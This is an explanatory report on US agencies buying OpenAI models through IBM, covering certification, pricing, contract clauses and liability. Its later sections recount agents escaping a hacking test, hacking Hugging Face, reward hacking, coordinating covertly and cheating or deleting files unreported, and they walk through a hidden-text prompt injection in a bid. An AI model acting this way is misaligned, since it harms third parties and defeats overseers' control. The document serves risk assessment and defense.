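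The models arrived so quickly because FedRAMP certifies the service, and OpenAI can add new models to a service that is already certified. This keeps agencies up to date, but it also means that certification didn't include a separate FedRAMP decision on GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI's models, including Sol, broke into Hugging Face that same month and FedRAMP's director publicly criticized lax security at AI developers. An agency that relies on a model for casework should control when its tool switches to a new one, and repeat its own tests before the switch.

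The Pentagon took much longer. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI portal for about 3 million military and civilian staff. In June an OpenAI official expected the launch in early July, but ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, almost seven months after the announcement. A former defense official told Nextgov/FCW that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment for such a product, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

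*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil has IL5 approval. It launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks. The Pentagon said more features would follow. It expects staff to use the product for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials from the Pentagon and OpenAI said they didn't want the portal's models used in combat.

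Google's Gemini had been on the portal since December 2025, and Grok joined on the same day as ChatGPT. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that the department had acted illegally. An agency can therefore lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the model's security certification.

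Neither Kelley nor Nextgov/FCW mentions IBM in connection with these deployments. The health department and the Pentagon got ChatGPT ready-made, so they had less need for an integrator.

### Early government access to new models

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in late June, as a preview for a small group of partners. Kelley reports that OpenAI described the preview as including "engagement with the U.S. government". An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, says OpenAI limited this first release at the government's request.

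The request came in the same month as an executive order that called for developers to voluntarily let the government use their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis argues that the result works like a licensing system anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI was therefore deciding how to respond to the government while its main competitor's best products were off the market, which would give a company good reason to treat a voluntary request as mandatory.

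This arrangement is separate from FedRAMP. Even if the government has seen a model early, an agency can use it with federal data only through an approved service. The arrangement is also much harder for outsiders to assess. FedRAMP publishes its rules and a list of certified services, while The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about how it tests new models.

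## What agencies pay and who is responsible

US agencies can buy OpenAI's products at half price through OneGov, a program in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates discounts with suppliers for the whole government. Each agency then places its own order and pays from its own budget.

### From one dollar to half price

In August 2025, GSA announced OpenAI's first OneGov offer (GSA, 2025). Any federal agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for a total of $1, however many people it employed. The offer also included unlimited use of advanced models for a further 60 days.

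That deal ended on 30 September 2026, and agencies now pay for what they use. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI waives its usual license fee of $15 per user per month, halves the price of usage and requires no minimum spend. The offer runs to the end of 2028, covers ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and is also open to state, local and tribal governments (OpenAI, 2026). Any government body that OpenAI verifies can also get Daybreak Blue, the lower level of access to its security models, at half price. Daybreak Red, which includes the specialized cyber models, costs full price and requires a separate request.

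Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said the early deals let agencies try AI before committing to a long acquisition, and called payment by use "the next logical step". GSA credits OneGov's AI agreements with giving some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools and saving about $1.4 billion, or about $400 per employee. GSA didn't explain the calculation in its announcement. If it compared the discounted prices with list prices, the total includes savings on licenses that agencies might never have bought.

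### The bill for an agency of 10,000

Take an invented agency with 10,000 staff whose use of the models would cost $200,000 a month at list price. Over the 27 months it would pay:

| | List price | OneGov price |
|---|---|---|
| License fees | $4.05 million | $0 |
| Usage | $5.4 million | $2.7 million |
| Total | $9.45 million | $2.7 million |

If only 3,000 employees needed ChatGPT, the agency would not have bought 10,000 licenses at list price. Its list-price bill would have been about $6.6 million, so the discount would have saved it $3.9 million instead of the apparent $6.75 million (71%).

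The agency paid $1 for its first year under the old deal and would pay $1.2 million a year under the new one. The two offers aren't identical, since the old one included unlimited use of advanced models for only 60 days.

These totals assume flat usage, which is unlikely. If usage grew by 5% a month, the discounted bill would reach about $5.5 million over the 27 months. At 10%, it would be $12.1 million.

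### Why agents make the bill hard to predict

The number of employees is a poor guide to token usage once employees give work to agents. A person who asks a chatbot one question about a short document might use a few thousand tokens. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually rereads what it has already done, so a single task can use many more.

Suppose each step of a job adds 2,000 tokens to its record, and the model rereads the whole record at every step. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 60,000 at the thirtieth, for a total of 930,000 over 30 steps. A 60-step job takes about 3.7 million tokens, so doubling the steps almost quadruples the cost. At $2.58 per million tokens, the average on IBM's consulting platform, the shorter job costs $2.40 and the longer one $9.44. The agency's $200,000 of monthly usage would cover about eight short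 jobs per employee, or two long ones.

Real bills should rise less steeply, because suppliers often charge less for text the model has just read and good software trims the record. But a caseworker can't tell beforehand whether an agent will need 30 steps or 60, because it may hit an error and try again, or start other agents to help. The most capable models also cost more per token.

OpenAI offers agencies usage estimates and spending controls. Federal agencies need these controls because they can't legally spend more than Congress has given them. But a strict monthly limit could stop casework before the month ends. A pilot that measures the cost of each finished case, including failed attempts, would give an agency a better basis for its budget than any per-employee estimate.

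The agency also pays the integrator's fees, which OpenAI's discount doesn't reduce and which may be larger than the bill for the models. If IBM supplied three people at a hypothetical rate of $250 an hour, and each worked 1,800 hours a year, the agency would pay IBM $1.35 million, more than its annual bill for the models.

### Ways to buy, and whether the discount covers IBM's projects

Agencies can order directly from OpenAI, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. Federal orders go through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts with prices and terms already agreed. Buying directly gives the agency its own OpenAI account and the clearest claim to the discount.

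A reseller handles the paperwork and can put several suppliers' products on one order. Carahsoft, a Virginia company that sells many suppliers' software to government, is a likely choice. GSA's announcement doesn't name any resellers, so an agency should check that a quote from Carahsoft includes the OneGov terms.

A cloud marketplace adds the purchase to a bill the agency already pays, for example to Amazon. Buying this way may not be the same as using OpenAI's models on Amazon's own AI service. OpenAI says the discount applies to "eligible first-party usage", which suggests services that OpenAI runs itself. GSA says the discount includes models in FedRAMP-authorized environments, but agencies with High data can't use OpenAI's own service. They have to use the models through another company's government cloud, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, and may pay full price.

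An agency can also get the models through a project run by an integrator such as IBM. Neither OpenAI nor GSA mentions IBM in its terms, so it's unclear whether the discount applies when IBM delivers the work. It probably depends on whose account the requests go through. If the agency orders the models itself and IBM connects its software to that account, the agency is the customer and should get the discount. If IBM buys the tokens and includes them in its price, IBM is the customer, and no public terms entitle it to the government rate. The agency should settle this before signing and ask IBM to quote the models separately.

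### California's agreement

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement that lets California's state and local agencies use ChatGPT Enterprise with no license fee, half-price usage and no minimum. State and local governments could already get these terms through OneGov, so the agreement mainly gives Californian agencies their own way to buy. They request a quote through the state's OpenAI listing and submit Form 20A, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026).

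California had made a similar half-price deal with Anthropic in the summer (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*). The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the July attack on Hugging Face, but the state still bought from the company within a few weeks.

In its announcement, OpenAI predicts faster processing of applications, but its best example is translation in Minnesota. Linguists there use ChatGPT to draft translations and then check them, and work that used to take weeks now takes less than 48 hours. Because the linguists can judge the drafts themselves, translation is a safer use than one where staff would have to trust the answer.

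### IBM's federal business

IBM already has a large federal business, although its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told analysts in April 2025 that it brought in less than 5% of the company's revenue. He described much of the business as essential, including processing veterans' benefit claims and work on payroll and GSA's purchasing systems.

Krishna had a reason to stress this. In February 2025, GSA had told agencies to review their contracts with ten large consulting firms, including IBM, and justify the ones they wanted to keep. GSA also pressed the firms for lower prices and for contracts that pay for results. In April, IBM reported that the government had ended 15 of its contracts, worth about $100 million in future payments, which is less than IBM now takes in on an average day.

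The review makes the OpenAI partnership both more useful to IBM and harder to sell. IBM can offer AI as a way to do the same work for less, at the fixed prices it says it prefers. But an agency under pressure to justify its spending on consultants may prefer to buy ChatGPT directly and use the training that OpenAI includes. IBM's best prospects are probably the agencies whose systems it already maintains, because it knows their old programs and has contracts in place.

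### The rules for agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, issued two memoranda in April 2025 that govern how federal agencies use and buy AI. GSA still cited both in September 2026.

M-25-21, on using AI, has its strictest rules for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and keep a person able to intervene. People harmed by a bad decision must have a way to appeal. The invented agency that compensates farmers for storm damage would have to consider whether its tool is high-impact. A tool that drafts letters might not be, but it probably would be if caseworkers began refusing claims because it listed a document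 as missing.

M-25-22, the memo on buying AI, tells agencies to avoid lock-in to one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data elsewhere. It also requires contracts to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

Both memoranda bind agencies only. IBM and OpenAI have to follow these rules only if the agency writes them into a contract.

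### GSA's clause for contractors

GSA now has standard contract language on AI that binds companies. Its clause on protecting data in large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that applies immediately and lasts until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal regulation. GSA (2026) instructs its purchasing staff to follow such deviations instead of the ordinary text. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

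The GSA's AI contract clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the prime contractor (the company that holds the contract) must use its best efforts to vet and oversee subcontractors, report a material violation within 72 hours, and pass the clause's requirements on to subcontractors that develop, deploy or run the model. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service.

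Will (2026) adds in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors have seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers worse. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it ends an order because the contractor failed, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

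The clause is part of GSA's own purchasing rules, so it doesn't automatically cover a contract that another department signed with IBM independently. GSA's contracting officers can add it to existing GSA contracts but don't have to. The clause also generally excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally. IBM could therefore argue that it doesn't apply when IBM's consultants use OpenAI's models in IBM Consulting Advantage, an internal tool, and hand over only the results. That argument is weaker if the consultants load government data into the platform, and an agency can avoid it by naming the platform in the contract.

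### Who answers for a failure

The agency answers to the public whatever the cause. A farmer who wrongly loses compensation appeals to the agency, not to IBM or OpenAI. Whether the agency can then recover anything from either company depends on its contracts. For the storm-damage tool, responsibility would probably fall as follows:

| What goes wrong | If the agency buys the models itself | If IBM includes the models in its contract |
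|---|---|---|
| IBM's code shows a caseworker the wrong farmer's file | IBM | IBM |
| OpenAI's service leaks stored claims | OpenAI | IBM, which may have a claim against OpenAI |
| A new version of the model misses more documents | OpenAI must report the change, and IBM must adjust the tool if its contract covers maintenance | IBM |
| A caseworker sends a wrong letter without reading it | The agency | The agency |

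If IBM includes the models, OpenAI would count as IBM's subcontractor under GSA's clause, because it would handle government data as part of IBM's contract. IBM would then need OpenAI to accept terms that may differ from its standard ones. In June, *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) warned that a prime contractor could face a conflict between the draft clause and its AI supplier's terms. The final clause determines which terms take priority between the government and the contractor, but it can't change a private contract between IBM and OpenAI. As an Elite partner, IBM may have negotiated suitable terms, though neither company has said so.

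If an agency has separate contracts with IBM and OpenAI and the tool overlooks a document, IBM can blame OpenAI's model, and OpenAI can blame the instructions IBM's software gave the model. The agency could settle the dispute only if it had kept a log of the instructions, the documents, the model version and the answer.

An ordinary wrong answer may not breach anyone's contract. GSA's clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, and a supplier can meet that standard with a model that misreads one claim in fifty. An agency that wants a stricter standard has to write it into the contract. For example, the contract could require the tool to find at least 98% of the missing documents in 500 test claims and require IBM to rerun the test whenever the model changes.

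Most agencies would probably do best to order the models themselves, which gives them the strongest claim to the discount, and to make IBM responsible for whether the finished system passes the test. IBM may charge more for accepting that risk, since it doesn't control the model. But it chooses how to use the model and is better placed than the agency to notice when the system stops working.

### Depending on one supplier

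The discounts let agencies try the models without a large commitment, and small towns get the same rate as federal departments. The terms last for more than two years, and agencies can leave at any time because there is no minimum spend.

Leaving a supplier gets harder as staff build their work around its product. By the end of 2028, the hypothetical agency might have hundreds of automated procedures that it has tested only with OpenAI's models. If OpenAI then restored its current list prices, the agency's monthly bill would rise from $100,000 to $350,000 for the same use. The end of the $1 deal is a mild example of how an introductory offer can lead to a substantial bill.

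Competition should limit any price increase. Anthropic offers US governments 40% off Claude, according to Constantin, and OpenAI would risk losing customers if it raised prices sharply. But agencies can leave only if they are able to switch. They would need to keep their instructions, test cases and records outside OpenAI's products, and occasionally run the tests on a competing model. IBM could help, because its platform works with several suppliers' models, but agencies might then depend on IBM instead.

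An agency can also lose a supplier for political reasons, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic held to its limits on surveillance and weapons, the government ordered agencies to stop using its products.

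The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a serious argument about who should set limits on military use of AI. The military answers to elected officials and the courts, and it can't plan operations around a tool whose maker may forbid some lawful uses. But a supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and companies can normally decide what they sell and on what terms. In August, a court ruled that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic illegally, but that ruling doesn't settle who should set the limits. OpenAI also set limits when it announced a Defense Department pilot worth up to $200 million in 2025, saying that every use had to comply with its usage policies.

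The March draft of GSA's contract clause would have stopped an AI system from refusing work because of its supplier's own policies, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA removed that rule from the June draft, and Will's account of the final version doesn't mention its return. Agencies and suppliers therefore still have to negotiate these limits contract by contract. An agency should check whether it can accept OpenAI's usage policies before IBM builds a system on OpenAI's models.

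## What the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's models means for the security claim

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and datasets. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family that IBM named in August. The breach shows what these models can do when controls fail, though the conditions were very different from those in a government office.

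### How the models got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, it had turned off safeguards that normally block such work. It had also placed the models in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and broke in to get them.

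OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some internal data. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI said the breach didn't affect its own customers' data.

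| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message system, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test, but they let it continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
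| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 13 August | IBM announces its partnership with OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack three days before OpenAI's alert went off, and by then the agents had been online for 11 days. IBM announced the partnership 13 days before the technical report came out, so it either had a private account from OpenAI or went ahead without a full explanation.

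When Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked its requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face trusted access to its security models. An agency that expects to rely on OpenAI's models after an attack should arrange that access in advance.

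### What OpenAI found and changed

Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a detailed and often unflattering report a month later.

The main cause was reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. The agents were looking for the answers instead of solving the problems, and they rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

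Much of the break-in served no purpose. Most agents already had the correct answer to the test, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read the public version of the scoring rules, which also required the right method. OpenAI's version didn't check the method.

Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". The agents could not reliably distinguish a person with authority from another agent that only sounded authoritative.

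Warning signs appeared before the hacking test. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agent worked on the problem for a long time, then tried and failed to get around the block on internet access. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. IBM wants these agents to do office work, where a spreadsheet with broken links is an ordinary problem.

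OpenAI argues that its commercial safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and supporting software from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack systems during ExploitGym by as much as a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI also says its current monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Neither protection was running at the time, and OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident, so testing them on that same incident favors them.

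OpenAI has since locked away the research model that did most of the damage, isolated its test environments more strictly and paused some training. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. If staff receive a severe alert and can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task is impossible.

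### The FedRAMP director's warning and IBM's response

On 23 July FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, criticized companies that say they lack the resources to fix known flaws exposed to the internet within days. He told an audience of cloud suppliers that if they approached security that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". Kelley quotes this as a comment on how AI developers handle security, but Nextgov/FCW's fuller account, *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026), presents it as a criticism of slow patching, as does MeriTalk, which covers federal technology.

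Waterman cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence that attacks will move faster than human security teams can. He didn't accuse OpenAI of slow repairs or announce action against any supplier. FedRAMP's rules expect suppliers to start reducing the risk from the most serious exposed flaws within two or four days, depending on the possible harm. Those deadlines wouldn't have prevented the breakout, because the agents used flaws that were unknown at the time.

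IBM had an obvious opportunity to discuss the incident when it published its annual study of data breaches (IBM, 2026) on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. It warned about threats from frontier models, but neither its press release nor its longer article on the findings, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), mentions Hugging Face. IBM may have commented elsewhere or spoken to clients privately.

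### Three meanings of "secure"

A buyer could take "secure AI" to mean that the cloud service protects its data, that the application IBM builds is safe from attack, or that the model does what people intend. FedRAMP, IBM and OpenAI each cover part of this.

| What should be secure | FedRAMP | IBM's security services | OpenAI's own testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud service | Examines the certified service | Concentrate on the client's systems | Checks OpenAI's own defenses |
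| The application built on it | Leaves this to the agency | Look for flaws in the code and respond to attacks | Doesn't cover the agency's application |
| The model's behavior | Doesn't examine it | No published test | Examines it in scenarios that OpenAI designs |

FedRAMP's certification covers only the listed service, and presumably did not cover the research systems where the breach began. OpenAI could therefore have met every FedRAMP requirement for ChatGPT while its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

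IBM's code scanning might find that a benefits tool lets any employee open any file, but it wouldn't show whether an agent with permission to open a file will do something harmful with it. The agent's behavior depends on the model and on the instructions IBM gives it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a new direct test of model behavior based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but a result of zero doesn't rule out rare failures. Even 100 clean runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The test also can't include every tool, instruction and record that an agency might later connect to the model.

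Somebody still has to test the finished combination of OpenAI's model, IBM's software and the agency's data, because none of the three checks does that.

### A hidden instruction in a supplier's bid

Prompt injection can defeat a system even when the cloud service is secure and the model otherwise follows its instructions. Indirect prompt injection reaches an agent through material it retrieves, such as "a document, tool result, ticket or page" (Salbego, 2026, *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*).

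Suppose a government purchasing office uses an AI agent to compare ten bids for road repairs. The agent can read the bids, look up past contracts and send email. One bidder adds an instruction in white text on a white page to rank its bid first and email it the other bidders' prices. The purchasing officer can't see the instruction, but the software that extracts text from the document includes it. The model then receives the officer's request and the bidder's instruction together as text, and has to distinguish which one to follow.

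OpenAI trains its models to give more weight to instructions from users and developers than to text found in documents. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in OpenAI's October results, one recent model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. At the rate for indirect attacks, about 29 of every 1,000 hostile documents would succeed. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who submitted 24 different documents would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one through.

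A high score can also mislead people about how a model handles new attacks. Anthropic commissioned a test of a Claude Code feature that automatically approves the agent's actions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks worked. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a security researcher, Johann Rehberger, then designed his own attack and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. He used a web page that made a harmful action look like the natural next step in an ordinary job. Because the page contained no harmful command, a defense that searches for suspicious instructions could easily miss it.

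Some models are far weaker. Faisal reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, attacked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL successfully "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". Since 94.3% of 15 isn't a whole number, this probably means that at least one of 15 attempts worked in 94.3% of cases. If so, and if the attempts were independent, an attack with only a 17% chance of working on each attempt would produce the same result. Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test, although OpenAI's did better on cheating. A buyer needs both results, because a model that resists one problem may not resist the other.

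The purchasing office can limit the damage without knowing whether the model will be fooled. It could have a separate agent read each bid, with no access to the other bids, and allow email only to addresses the office has approved. The hidden line could still distort the ranking, so an official should compare the scores with the bids. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* recommends similar controls, including records that link an agent's actions to a person and narrow permissions enforced while the agent runs.

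*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were also developing tools for these attacks, aimed at AI agents. The risk is hard to avoid for a government office, which has to accept documents from strangers.

### How often current models misbehave

OpenAI's newest models have low cheating rates in outside tests. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal's article lists rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

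Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. An agent tidying up an agency's records could make a similar mistake.

The scores are uncertain enough that small differences between models mean little. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 50.9% is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it says it pays for the public ones itself under a conflict-of-interest policy.

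Earlier results were worse. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol attempting to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity tests. The models often did not disclose it afterward. AISI used a different test from Gray Swan's, so the drop from 12.6% to about 1% doesn't measure progress precisely.

IBM could reduce bad behavior by the models by writing better instructions, but a government agency would still need technical limits. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four the warning increased it.

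Low cheating rates are less reassuring if a model can tell that it is being tested. Transformer, an AI news publication, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this limited the value of its tests. OpenAI says Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. But it also says that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning, mostly when researchers told them to try. OpenAI's response to the July breach depends heavily on those monitors.

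### How often AI figures in real breaches

The breach at Hugging Face was very different from most AI-related breaches so far. IBM found that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, a 56% increase from the year before, which implies a share of about 16% then. Most of these involved faked voices or images of real people, or malicious software made with AI. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

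More than 20% of organizations reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. The most common causes were weaknesses around the model, with compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins accounting for 27% and badly configured cloud systems for another 27%. IBM also says that 92% of the organizations with such a breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole study, about 60% didn't use access controls on AI models and data. This suggests that access controls help, although organizations without them may also have other weaknesses.

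The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study for IBM. It covered breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) adds that the researchers used interviews and that the organizations came from 16 countries and 17 industries.

Every organization in the study had suffered a breach, so the "one in five" figure measures how often AI was a target among breached organizations, not how likely an agency is to have an AI-related breach. IBM's average cost for prompt injection, $5.89 million, is also uncertain because it comes from only a fraction of the about 120 to 130 organizations that reported any attack on their AI. IBM sells many of the protections it recommends, and the data end before the July incident.

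The study supports fixing permissions and cloud settings first when an agency starts a project with IBM. It contains little about agents that attack other systems on their own, because those cases are too new.

### What the breach means for an agency's own system

There is a good case that the July breach is weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI had removed safeguards and asked the models to attack software. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, on tasks that may have had no solution. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. An agent that drafts letters to taxpayers, with a few permissions and a person checking its work, operates under very different conditions.

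But the case is weaker for some of what IBM sells. The large reduction OpenAI measured came from the instructions and software around the model in OpenAI's own products. If IBM builds its own agent on OpenAI's API, it has to supply equivalent protections. IBM's security services may also use models with fewer restrictions, which brings them closer to the test conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents also reproduced one of the attacks and copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page.

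The harsher reading is more convincing as a judgment of OpenAI's own security in July. OpenAI can fairly say that the agents used unknown flaws in another company's software, which even a careful organization might have missed. That defense doesn't cover the warnings in May and June, or restarting the tests before OpenAI understood what the agents had been doing. The breach also wasn't isolated. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that two more of OpenAI's models had escaped tests. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

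The breach doesn't show that OpenAI's government service is unsafe, but it does mean an agency shouldn't rely on OpenAI alone to notice when an agent goes wrong. The agency should keep its own logs and its own means of shutting the agent down. Before accepting IBM's system, it could also run a simple test that repeats the most relevant part of the incident. It could give the agent a claim with a missing document and a broken link, then see whether the agent reports the problem or looks for another way in.
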